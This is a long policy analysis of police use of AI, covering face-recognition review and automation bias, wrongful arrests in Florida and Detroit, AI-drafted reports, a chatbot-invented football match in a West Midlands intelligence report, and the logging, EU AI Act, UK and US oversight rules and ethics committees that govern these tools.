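Machine help can still improve accuracy overall. In five experiments for *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2023), Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock gave people the decisions of a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. People did better with the system than without it, but worse than the system did alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs of faces that people find easy unaided. A human reviewer added to catch the software's errors may therefore miss many of them and introduce some new ones.

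Most of the people in the face experiments were volunteers whose decisions could not affect a real case or harm an innocent person. Real examiners have more training and more reason to be careful, but they may also have a detective waiting for them to identify someone.

### Training and screen design

Experience with face recognition software doesn't seem to be enough to make people good at reviewing its results. David White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked people to review candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adults, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points. They still made many errors, but the gap is large enough to justify having specialists do this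 review.

*Do Professional Facial Image Comparison Training Courses Work?* (Towler et al., 2019) found that short courses produced no general improvement in accuracy, although 93% of trainees believed they had improved. A police force should therefore test its operators after training instead of asking them whether it helped.

Teaching people where to look is more promising. In *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, Towler and colleagues (2021) told novices to concentrate on the ears and on marks such as scars and freckles, which expert examiners find most useful. The training took six minutes and improved accuracy by 6%, about half of the experts' advantage. It won't help much when a still is too blurred to show the ears, which is another reason to reject such images.

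The software could also reduce its influence on the examiner by shuffling the candidates and hiding their scores until the examiner has recorded an answer. This withholds some useful information at first, since the right person, if listed, is usually near the top, and the examiner has to study more faces. But the force can reveal the ranking afterwards and require a reason for any change of mind. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, Jonathon Phillips and colleagues (2018) found that combining one examiner's separate judgment with that of the best algorithm gave more accurate results than combining two examiners' judgments, which offers some support for keeping the judgments separate.

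### What agencies do in practice

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied seven federal law enforcement agencies for *Facial Recognition Services* (2023). All seven began using outside face-search services without requiring training. They ran about 60,000 of their roughly 63,000 searches while they had no training requirement. At the FBI, only 10 of the 196 staff who had accessed one of the services had completed the bureau's training.

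Local police often fail to corroborate a face match before making an arrest. For the *Washington Post* investigation *Arrested by AI* (2025), Douglas MacMillan, David Ovalle and Aaron Schaffer reviewed records from 23 police departments that had documented their use of facial recognition in detail. Fifteen of the departments, in 12 states, had arrested people after a face match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own rules. The 23 are not a random sample, and departments that keep no detailed records could be better or worse. But the finding shows that officers break the corroboration rule in many places, not just in a few badly run departments.

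### Jacksonville's rules and arrests

The clearest example is from Jacksonville, Florida, where three wrongful arrests became public between 2024 and autumn 2026. In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a young girl to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. According to the ACLU's complaint, an officer photographed the security footage on a computer screen, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office received the shadowed, low-resolution pictures. A sergeant there ran a search and reported "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away.

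The complaint describes information at each stage that should have stopped the case. The picture was poor. Dillon told the investigating officer by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager had said the offender was a regular customer. A search of number plate cameras found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the crime. This is weak evidence on its own, since he could have come in another car. The police apparently never asked McDonald's for its mobile ordering records, which might have identified the offender.

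Instead, police showed the manager a lineup more than two months after the incident. She had been too busy that night to see everything the man did, but she said she was "100%" sure it was Dillon. The officer cited the 93% match and the lineup in the warrant application but left out the phone call, the plate search and the distance to Dillon's home. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October. No court has yet tested these allegations, which come from a lawsuit, but the dropped charges are not in dispute.

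The second man, Jalil Richardson, lived in North Carolina. A victim had unknowingly bought a stolen car from a man he met outside a Jacksonville supermarket, and the sheriff's office got an "85% match" to Richardson. He spent more than 50 days in jail before his lawyer produced timesheets showing he had been at work in North Carolina, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026). According to the ACLU's complaint, he was in jail for nearly three months.

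The sheriff's office replied that facial recognition was not the deciding factor. The victim and his brother had each spent about half an hour with the seller, and both picked Richardson from lineups at separate times. This defence is stronger than the one police have in Dillon's case, because the brothers had a good look at the offender. However, Richardson was in the lineups because of the software match, and a phone call to his employer could have cleared him. The office also described the score as "a probability rating" of similarity, which is likely to encourage officers to read 85% as the chance that they have the right man.

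In September, Payne (2026) reported the third case in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. Jacksonville officers wrongly arrested a 38-year-old man she calls Nick, who lost $45,000 and was kept from his daughter for a time by a court order. In October, Webster-Bass (2026) followed up on the deputy responsible in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*.

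All the agencies involved in Dillon's case had said that a match was only a lead.

| Agency | Its rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Jacksonville Beach police | Results are "strictly investigative leads", and officers must act on the agency's own determination of identity | The officer used a lineup built around the match to get a warrant |
| Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | Its policies say that a result is not a positive identification | A sergeant reported a "93% match", allegedly with no warning and no second reviewer |
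| Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs a face database that Jacksonville uses | Results are "an investigative tool only" and need independent investigation | It blamed the Jacksonville Beach officer after the arrest |

Pinellas County had an agreement requiring Jacksonville Beach to send officers for training, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. The sheriff of Jacksonville told Action News Jax that if an officer offered a face match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, he would probably kick that officer out of his office.

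In its complaint, the ACLU identifies the weakness in the Jacksonville Beach rule, which required officers to determine identity themselves but didn't specify how. An officer could reasonably think that a lineup was enough. A usable rule would list what counts as corroboration, exclude lineups based on the match, and require a supervisor to read the warrant application alongside any evidence that the suspect is the wrong person.

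### Detroit's stricter rule

Detroit's 2019 policy said in capital letters that a facial recognition result was not a positive identification. In February 2023, while that policy was in force, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a false match and a photo lineup.

In 2024 Detroit paid $300,000 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested in 2020. Under the settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed only by a lineup. They need independent evidence before they put someone identified by a face search in a lineup. The city also agreed to train officers and to review past cases in which police had used face searches to get warrants. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

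The ACLU's complaint lists six people whom police in Florida, Arizona, New York and elsewhere wrongly arrested after the settlement. None of the arrests was in Detroit, which accounts for three of the earlier cases. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the numbers are small and wrongful arrests can take years to come to light. Kimberlee Williams's arrest in June 2021, for example, became public only in April 2026. Detroit could provide better evidence by publishing how many face searches led to a lineup or an arrest before and after the change, and how many of those cases prosecutors later dropped.

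### AI-drafted police reports

Checking generated text takes much longer than checking a face search, because reviewers have to compare a document with everything it is supposed to describe, rather than compare two pictures. Products such as Axon's Draft One turn the sound from an officer's body-worn camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. In *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports, Ian Adams and colleagues found that AI report drafting produced no significant saving in time. Newer tools may be faster, but a time saving that comes mostly from less checking is a warning sign.

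Some mistakes in AI-drafted reports are easy to find, such as when software in Heber City, Utah, picked up a Disney film playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. A wrong date or a threat attributed to the wrong brother is harder to spot because it looks like the rest of the report. Osborne studies cognitive bias at PHF Science, the New Zealand institute behind Lumi. In *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*, she points out that people tend to find text more credible when it is easy to read, and that reviewers become less careful after a tool has been right many times.

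Reading an AI draft may also change what an officer remembers. Suppose the recording picks up a shout of "he's got a knife" and the draft states that the suspect had a knife. An officer who saw only something shiny may read the draft and become sure that it was a knife. It would be safer for the officer to write a short account from memory before seeing the draft, just as an examiner should record an answer before seeing the software's ranking.

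Prosecutors in King County, Washington, have told police that they won't accept AI-assisted reports, according to Forensic Focus' *Managing GenAI Risk In Police Investigations*. The article recommends that a report drafted with AI include a disclosure statement, a human accuracy check and references to its sources. It also recommends that agencies save the prompts and drafts, and forbid the use of AI to write statements of probable cause.

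Some states now require police to disclose their use of AI in reports, including Utah, which passed a law in 2025. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police to state in a report if AI was used to write any part of it and to name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct, and the agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. Keeping the draft is the most useful of these duties because a defence lawyer can use it to see what the officer changed. The disclosure statement does not identify which sentences AI wrote. If officers sign hundreds of drafts and hardly ever change a word, a supervisor has good reason to compare some of them with the recordings.

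### The football match that never happened

A chatbot's mistake can also affect people before any crime has taken place. In October 2025, officials in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa, on advice from West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

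The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that the force did not use AI, and blamed the false match on an ordinary internet search. In January 2026 he wrote to the committee to apologise after learning that the false match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Two days later Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reported several inaccuracies in the force's evidence. He also found that confirmation bias had influenced the evidence, because the force had looked for information that supported a ban. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired that week.

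Copilot's error was only part of the reason for the ban. The inspector also criticised the force's account of violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, which did not come from a chatbot. The made-up match went unchecked partly because it fitted what the force already believed. Anyone could have checked it against a fixture list in a minute, but people are less likely to check a claim that supports their argument.

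The force also had no reliable record of where the claim came from; otherwise, its chief would not have given Parliament the wrong explanation. A body that reviews proposed projects, such as the West Midlands data ethics committee, won't see an individual question that somebody types into office software. The force therefore needs a simpler rule that every factual claim in an intelligence report must have a source that a second person has opened. A chatbot's answer doesn't count as a source, although a web page it links to might.

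### When human review works

Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Action News Jax that facial recognition is too dangerous for police to use at all. The ACLU of Minnesota says police departments routinely warn officers not to treat a match as an identification, and argues that wrongful arrests show these warnings don't work.

Others blame the investigations. Ann Liebschutz, a government affairs specialist, said that officers can avoid mistaken arrests by applying proper standards before they seek a warrant, according to News4Jax's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026). The Florida cases support her. Richardson's timesheets were enough to clear him, and checking them required no understanding of neural networks. Known wrongful arrests are also few compared with the number of searches, though many people who plead guilty or have their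 charges dropped may never learn that police used the software.

There is strong evidence that a warning alone fails, but few of the agencies in these cases seem to have tried careful review, so the cases don't show that it fails too. Osborne says that reviewers need the capability, authority, time, training and information to challenge a tool. In Dillon's case, the officer who received the "93% match" allegedly had neither the other candidates nor any assessment of the picture's quality, so he had little information for checking the match.

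Proper review need not take much staff time. If an examiner spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 25,000 monthly searches of the British police database, and a second examiner spent ten minutes on the fifth of searches where the first saw a match, the reviews would take about 5,000 hours a month. That is fewer than 40 full-time examiners working 130 hours a month each, or less than one for each of the 43 forces in England and Wales. Difficult images would take longer, but a force that can't spare the time could run fewer searches.

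The force should also log enough to tell whether its reviewers are catching errors. For each search, it would record the examiner's answer before and after seeing the score, the second reviewer's answer, the time each of them took, the corroboration the officer found, and how the case ended. The force could then add test searches in which the right person is deliberately missing from the database. If an examiner accepts a candidate in 3 out of 10 of these tests, the force can estimate how often that check fails, and can retrain or replace the examiner before a false match puts an innocent person in jail.

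## Accountability: records, inspection and legal duties

A log of examiners' answers helps a police force find its own mistakes, but accountability requires four things: a record of what people did, somebody outside the investigation who is entitled to inspect it, a duty to answer that person's questions, and a consequence for the force or a remedy for anyone it harmed.

Accountability depends on records, inspection and legal duties, and the absence of one can make the others useless. In Tybear Miles's case, the New Jersey state police had no record of any search, so a right to inspect their records would not have helped him. The Metropolitan Police received a reprimand and an enforcement notice over its use of Auror, but neither compensated the people whose details staff had uploaded. Those people would have to bring their own claims.

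### What to record about one search

A usable log of the search for the shop robber would let a stranger reconstruct it a year later.

| Entry | What the log holds | What it lets somebody check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Case number, offence, and the names of the investigator and any approving supervisor | Whether the police had a lawful reason to search |
| Probe image | The original still, the edited copy and a list of the edits | Whether editing changed the face |
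| Software | Product and version | Whether an update or known fault affected the result |
| Database | Its name and the number of photographs in it that day | How many strangers the search could have returned |
| Settings | Match threshold and maximum number of candidates | Whether the operator followed the force's policy |
| Result | Every candidate with rank and score, or an empty list | Who else the software suggested |
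| Human review | Each examiner's name, answers and time taken | Whether the examiners worked independently |
| Report | The exact words sent to the investigator | Whether somebody presented a lead as an identification |
| Outcome | Corroboration, arrest, charge, disclosure and deletion date | Whether the match was right, and what the police did with it |

The software can fill in most of these entries automatically, which is more reliable than asking a busy operator to remember them. The outcome is harder to record because arrests and charges are usually in another system, but a shared case number can link the records. For a language model, the log would hold the instruction, any attached documents, the model's version, its output and the text the officer signed.

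The log should also include searches that find no match. In Francisco Arteaga's case, one agency searched and found no match before another agency's search returned his name, which a jury might well want to know.

The people who write a log may have a reason to change it. One protection is a hash, a short code calculated from an entry's contents that changes if anyone alters the entry. If each entry includes the hash of the one before it, an altered entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next. The police force could still rewrite the whole log, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outside body.

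An inspector can check a random sample of searches instead of reading every record. If 5% of searches had no lawful purpose, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The inspector has to choose the sample, and it cannot include searches that nobody logged. Comparing the force's log with the database operator's own count of searches would reveal some of the missing ones.

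UK law already requires part of this record. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, police must log when somebody consults or discloses personal data in an automated system and, as far as possible, who did it. They also had to log the reason until Parliament removed that duty in 2025. Officers now have less to record, but the reason is what an inspector most needs to tell a proper search from an improper one.

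### Public registers of algorithms

An algorithm register lists the tools an organisation has, whereas a log describes one use of a tool. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for register entries. Each entry starts with a short summary in plain language, then gives details of the tool's owner and supplier, its part in decisions, its data, its performance and its risks. The government has made the standard mandatory for central departments but not for police forces, and by 2025 police forces had published only a handful of entries.

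A handful is very few compared with the 70 criminal justice tools that the Northumbria researchers counted. Even a complete entry would show a defendant only that a force owns a tool, not whether officers used it on him. But his lawyer would know what to ask for, and a journalist or councillor could notice that a tool has no published test results.

The government plans a public registry of police AI that would show how forces checked each tool's reliability, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, but no further details have emerged. Police can fairly object to publishing everything, since an entry describing how a tool detects a particular fraud could help people avoid detection. A force could omit that detail and still publish the tool's name, purpose, supplier and error rates.

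### What the EU forbids police to do

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns more of the frameworks' advice into legal duties than British or American federal law does. It also bans some uses outright, and these bans have applied since February 2025. The amended text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Four of the bans matter most to police:

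- Predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.
- Building or expanding a face database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or CCTV, as Clearview did.
- Using people's biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. Police may still label or filter biometric data that they obtained lawfully.
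- Using live facial recognition in public places, except for three purposes.

Live use is permitted only to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; or to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list includes armed robbery but not shoplifting. A country must also pass its own law to allow live use. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, limiting its time, place and targets to what is strictly necessary. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

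Some of the bans are narrower than they sound. The ban on software that infers emotions covers workplaces and schools, so it does not stop police from using such software when interviewing suspects. The ban on predicting crime depends heavily on the word "solely". A supplier could argue that a risk score falls outside the ban because an officer also considers the facts of the case, and a court would have to decide whether the officer really did so.

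### High-risk systems

Most police AI that the Act regulates is classed as high-risk, which means it is legal but carries extra duties. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include face searches, assessing how likely somebody is to offend or reoffend, and evaluating the reliability of evidence. A laboratory's deepfake detector could fall under the last of these.

A listed system falls outside the category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. Software that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption. The supplier decides whether its own product qualifies, and must document its reasons and register the product. This self-assessment is a weak point for language models, because a company could call its summarising tool preparatory even though an omission from a summary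 may determine which suspect detectives pursue.

Before first using a high-risk system, a police force must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment covers how and how often the force will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what the force will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The force sends the results to a regulator. Since the 2026 amendments, the force has been able to include parts of its data protection impact assessment or refer to them. This avoids duplication, but a force that relies mostly on copied text may overlook rights other than privacy.

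Under the Act, public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. Entries for police systems, however, go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open. Officials at those bodies can check that a tool is registered, but defence lawyers and the public cannot.

### The robber search under the AI Act

Suppose police in an EU country search for the shop robber in 2028, when the high-risk duties apply. Police who use retrospective facial recognition to look for a particular suspect must generally request authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. But the Act exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. The still comes from footage of the robbery, so this search would probably be exempt.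 If officers already suspected a particular man and wanted to find his face in a week of railway station footage, they would have to request authorisation.

Two trained people with the necessary authority must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This is similar to the two-examiner check in the previous section, and the Act explicitly requires that reviewers be able to recognise automation bias. However, a country can exempt police from the two-person rule if the rule is considered disproportionate under its law. Countries short of examiners will be the most tempted to do so, although a second check may matter most there.

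The AI Act prohibits police from making a decision with adverse legal effects for someone based solely on a facial recognition match. An arrest based on a false match and a photo lineup would arguably satisfy this rule, since it would also rest on a witness's identification. Detroit's settlement prohibits such arrests, and EU countries can pass laws stricter than the Act.

The software's log must at least show when the search started and ended, which database it used, the picture that led to a match, and who verified the result. It need not include the match threshold, the software version, the other candidates, or the picture from a search that found no match. Police must keep the log for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise, but a robbery case can take longer than that to reach trial. They must also send regulators annual reports and document every search in the police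 file, which may preserve information after the log is deleted. A force would be wise to keep both the log and the file until the time for an appeal has passed.

Anyone who thinks police have broken the Act can complain to the regulator, which for police systems is normally the data protection authority. The regulator can order a force to correct or withdraw a system. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

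### The new dates

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the postponement to delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which made compliance harder than expected.

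The duties for stand-alone systems in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) names law enforcement among the areas covered, so this date applies to police use of face searches and risk scores. The duties for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

Tools already on the market may have longer to comply because the Act gives them a grace period. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Omnibus clarified the scope of this period. In the 2024 version, systems used by public authorities had until August 2030 to comply unless their design changed significantly. A police force could therefore buy a tool before the deadline and avoid the new duties for years, even though the oldest designs may need checking most.

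### What *Bridges* found deficient

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its most important judgment on police AI came from a legal challenge by Ed Bridges, whose face South Wales Police scanned on a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. He was not on a watchlist. He lost in the High Court, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal found the force's use of live facial recognition unlawful on three grounds.

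The interference with his privacy was not "in accordance with the law", because the force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One watchlist category covered people "where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone who interested the police. The court also found the force's data protection impact assessment deficient, for the reason given in the section on privacy.

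The third ground concerned equality. Public bodies in Great Britain must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, and the force had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased. The supplier withheld the training data for commercial reasons. Nobody proved that the software was biased, but the force lost because it had a duty to investigate for itself. A force that relies on a supplier's assurance when buying other software, such as a risk tool, is open to the same challenge.

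Bridges succeeded only in part. The court declared the past use unlawful, but it did not accept that the use had been disproportionate and did not ban the technology. Tech Policy Press' *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute* reports that the court also held that police policies could in principle provide a sufficient legal basis, which disappointed campaigners who wanted new legislation. Forces could therefore respond by writing better policies.

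On 21 April 2026 the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's 2024 policy on live facial recognition, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, had challenged the policy. Officers had stopped Thompson after the software confused him with his brother, who was on a watchlist. The judges considered whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights, but a clear policy can still permit unwise deployments. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out that the court's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

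### The British proposals of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the government said it would put police facial recognition on a statutory footing. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes specific powers and obligations for police and other public bodies, and a single independent body to take over and expand the work of the existing oversight roles. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government intends to legislate through the Police Reform Bill and that the rules would apply in England and Wales. These remain proposals until Parliament passes the bill.

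The Home Office also promises independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, a statutory code of practice that all forces must follow, and a separate code for businesses. In extreme cases, the new body could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force using the technology. This power would complete the chain of accountability, but using it would be slow, because the body would have to discover the problem, decide that it was extreme and persuade a judge. The force would carry on scanning in the meantime.

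Live facial recognition would have to be proportionate and "intelligence led", which the Home Office explains as using it only when officers believe wanted people could be in an area. In a busy part of London, that condition is probably met every day. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said she would not expect police to use the cameras to find somebody with an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. The announcement does not contain a statutory list of offences, which would settle whether police could use the cameras in such cases.

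William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the direction of the plan and wants the new body to have powers of audit, inspection and compliance. He has watched live deployments and seen differences in practice between forces, which national standards could reduce. But he lists seven matters on which the plan lacks detail, including which safeguards Parliament will put in the Act and which it will leave to the code, and who will judge whether a particular technology works and is acceptable. The division between Act and code matters because ministers can usually revise a code much more easily than an Act.

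Civil society groups had set out what they wanted before the government published its plan. In *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), Big Brother Watch complains that facial recognition has spread among police and businesses without any specific legislation. Liberty (2026), a human rights group, welcomed the commitment to a dedicated framework in May but said that safeguards should have come before the cameras. In its response to the consultation, it asked for a model inspired by the AI Act, with independent authorisation and a short list of legitimate purposes set out in legislation. Statewatch goes further in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* and proposes a general ban on live use, with the oversight body approving or refusing any exceptional request.

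The November announcement mentions no independent approval before each deployment, so it falls short of what either Liberty or Statewatch wanted. Ministers can reply that requiring approval would slow police operations that the public broadly supports. The government surveyed a representative sample of 3,920 adults, and Jones says people "by and large" support the technology. But support for catching dangerous offenders does not show that people want police to approve their own deployments, and the Home Office itself reports a demand for stronger safeguards.

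Scotland already has some of what England and Wales are planning. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Home Office consultation 2025 new legal framework for biometrics and forensics* describes a statutory code covering DNA, fingerprints and images, along with legal powers to make police comply and a way for people to complain to his office. The Scottish Parliament nominates and funds the commissioner, and he reports to it instead of to ministers. The body planned for England and Wales could copy that arrangement, since it will sometimes have to criticise technology that the Home Office has paid for.

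### American federal rules

The United States has no general federal statute on police AI. The main federal rules are in M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It applies to federal agencies such as the FBI, but not to the city and county police who make most arrests.

The memorandum defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. It presumes that certain uses, including identifying criminal suspects, meet this definition. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply minimum practices to high-impact AI. They must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, and give people a way to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system.

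The exceptions are broad. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice in writing if following it would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The agency has to track its waivers, report them to the budget office and normally publish a summary. Small, time-limited pilots can skip the minimum practices, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems. An agency can also decide that a use on the presumed list is not high-impact. An FBI official might reason that a face match is only a lead and so never a "principal basis" for an arrest, which is what the departments in the Florida cases said too.

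The waiver system has some value because it requires a named official to give reasons that others can later examine. But that official works for the agency that wants to use the tool. A person harmed by a bad waiver would probably need to sue under another law, since the memorandum is an instruction from one part of the government to another.

### Washington State's law

States and cities have written stricter rules. Washington State's facial recognition law, in force since July 2021, requires a state or local agency to tell its legislative body, such as a city council, that it intends to use the technology. The agency must also write an accountability report on the software, its purpose, its error rates and its effects on civil rights. It must hold public meetings and publish the final report at least 90 days before it starts using the software.

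Police need a warrant to use facial recognition for ongoing surveillance or live identification, except in emergencies or under a court order to find a missing person or identify a dead one. They may not search with a sketch or treat a match as the only basis for probable cause. They must also tell a defendant before trial that they used facial recognition on him, and keep records that allow an audit. Judges report each year on the surveillance warrants they granted or refused.

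This law covers more of the accountability chain than the federal memorandum because it gives the public, defendants and judges a role. It shares a weakness with the AI Act in that adding a lineup would satisfy the rule against relying on a match alone. An ordinary search for the shop robber would not need a warrant either.

### Who can stop a deployment

All of these systems let a police force stop using its own tools. They differ in who can make it stop.

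| System | Before use | After use begins |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A judge or independent authority can refuse live facial recognition | A regulator can order corrections or withdrawal; a refused authorisation ends the use |
| England and Wales now | Nobody outside the force has to approve | The Information Commissioner can order a force to stop processing data; a court can declare the use unlawful |
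| England and Wales, as proposed | The announcement mentions no outside approval | The new body could also ask a court for an injunction |
| US federal agencies | The agency's own officials | The agency's own officials |
| Washington State | A judge can refuse a warrant for live use or ongoing surveillance | A court can rule that police broke the law |

Elected bodies can also stop a tool by refusing to pay for it or by changing the law. In 2019, San Francisco's supervisors banned city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition.

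Approval in advance protects people better than a later order, because a court cannot undo a scan or a night in a cell. But requiring it for every search would take a lot of judges' time. British forces run about 25,000 retrospective searches a month, and spending five minutes on each would take a judge more than 2,000 hours. The EU requires approval for each live use but exempts most first searches for an unknown offender. This is therefore a reasonable approach, provided somebody audits a sample of the exempt searches. The Information Commissioner's audits in Britain show that outsiders can do this without stopping police work.

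### Binding rules or flexible guidance

Police leaders have good reasons to prefer guidance to legislation. Technology changes faster than legislation, and a rule written for cameras on vans may not suit body-worn cameras. A small force can adapt guidance to its staff and budget. Policies can also satisfy the courts, as the Metropolitan Police's did in Thompson's case. The delay to the AI Act also supports this preference, because the EU set a legal deadline before the standards companies needed were ready.

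Binding rules can also prevent useful work. The Home Office reports that fixed live facial recognition cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests in about six months, including those of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. It also reports that overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before, but without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can say how much of the fall the cameras caused. The arrests are still a benefit that stricter rules might have prevented. A pilot like this would be hard to fit within the AI Act's limits on purpose, time and place.

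Guidance is a weak restraint because the organisation it applies to can ignore or change it. Webster found no evidence that forces followed the national decision-making model, and police chiefs reversed their own decision on the match threshold within about a month. American federal rules changed almost as easily. After a new president took office, M-25-21 replaced a memorandum that was only about a year old. Guidance also gives an injured person little to rely on. Bridges won because he could rely on human rights, data protection and equality law, rather than on any departure from good practice by South Wales Police.

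A statute would not necessarily set stricter limits, however. Statewatch worries that new legislation will mainly give police new powers and access to more technology, and the British plan does promise "specific powers" as well as obligations. A vague statute could leave the public worse off, because police use of a technology would be harder to challenge if Parliament had expressly authorised it than if it relied on a force's own policy.

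Gikay (2026), a legal scholar at Brunel University, wants an independent body to set and enforce the standards, and a single route for complaints and redress. According to Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog responds to govt consultation*, the Information Commissioner wants the legislation itself to specify when and how police can use facial recognition, so that every regulator works from the same provisions.

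The two approaches suit different rules. The duties to keep a log, tell the defendant, stop when ordered and admit an inspector do not depend on how an algorithm works, so Parliament could write them into an Act now with little risk that they would go out of date. A match threshold depends on the algorithm, so a number fixed by statute would be wrong after the next software update. The threshold belongs in a code that the new body can revise after testing. Forces should have a legal duty to follow the code and to publish their reasons before they depart from it.

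## Independent ethics committees and their effect on projects

Until Parliament creates the new oversight body, police forces in England and Wales that want outsiders to review a tool before officers use it must arrange the review themselves. West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, has had a Data Ethics Committee since 2019, the first of its kind in British policing. The region's police and crime commissioner, an elected official who holds the chief constable to account, set it up and provides its staff. Most of its papers are public, so outsiders can compare its advice with what the police did next.

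### How the committee works

The members are volunteers with expertise in subjects such as data science, human rights law and social exclusion, joined by community representatives and senior staff from the force and the commissioner's office. They meet every three months, mainly to review projects from the Data Analytics Lab, the force's data science team. The lab and the senior officer responsible for a project send a briefing paper in advance, then present the project and answer questions.

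The committee then chooses from a fixed list of recommendations. It can advise approving a project, approving it with minor or major amendments, or rejecting it, or it can ask for more information. If police have already acted on the lab's work, the committee can advise them to continue or change what they are doing. These recommendations are advisory, and the chief constable makes the decision. The committee meets in private, but the commissioner publishes most of the minutes and papers.

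The table shows what the committee advised on 1 July 2020, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020). All seven votes were unanimous.

| Project | Advice | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Knife crime forecast | More information | Bias in the data, and aggressive policing in the predicted hotspots |
| Violence forecast | More information | The same |
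| Mental health incidents | More information | Vague aims and the use of health data |
| Drug-dealing networks | Major amendments | Treating exploited children as criminals |
| Organised exploitation | Major amendments | How police would use the tool and support people forced into crime |
| Modern slavery | Minor amendments | Too little involvement of outside partners |
| Most Serious Violence | Rejection | Unexplained accuracy and possible harm to young people |

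The lab had already dropped an eighth project after finding that reports of community tension could not predict violence. The meeting lasted two and a half hours, including a ten-minute break, which left less than 20 minutes for each of the eight projects. The committee asked the police to bring fewer projects, explain the mathematics in plain language, and always provide the legal advice and the data protection impact assessment.

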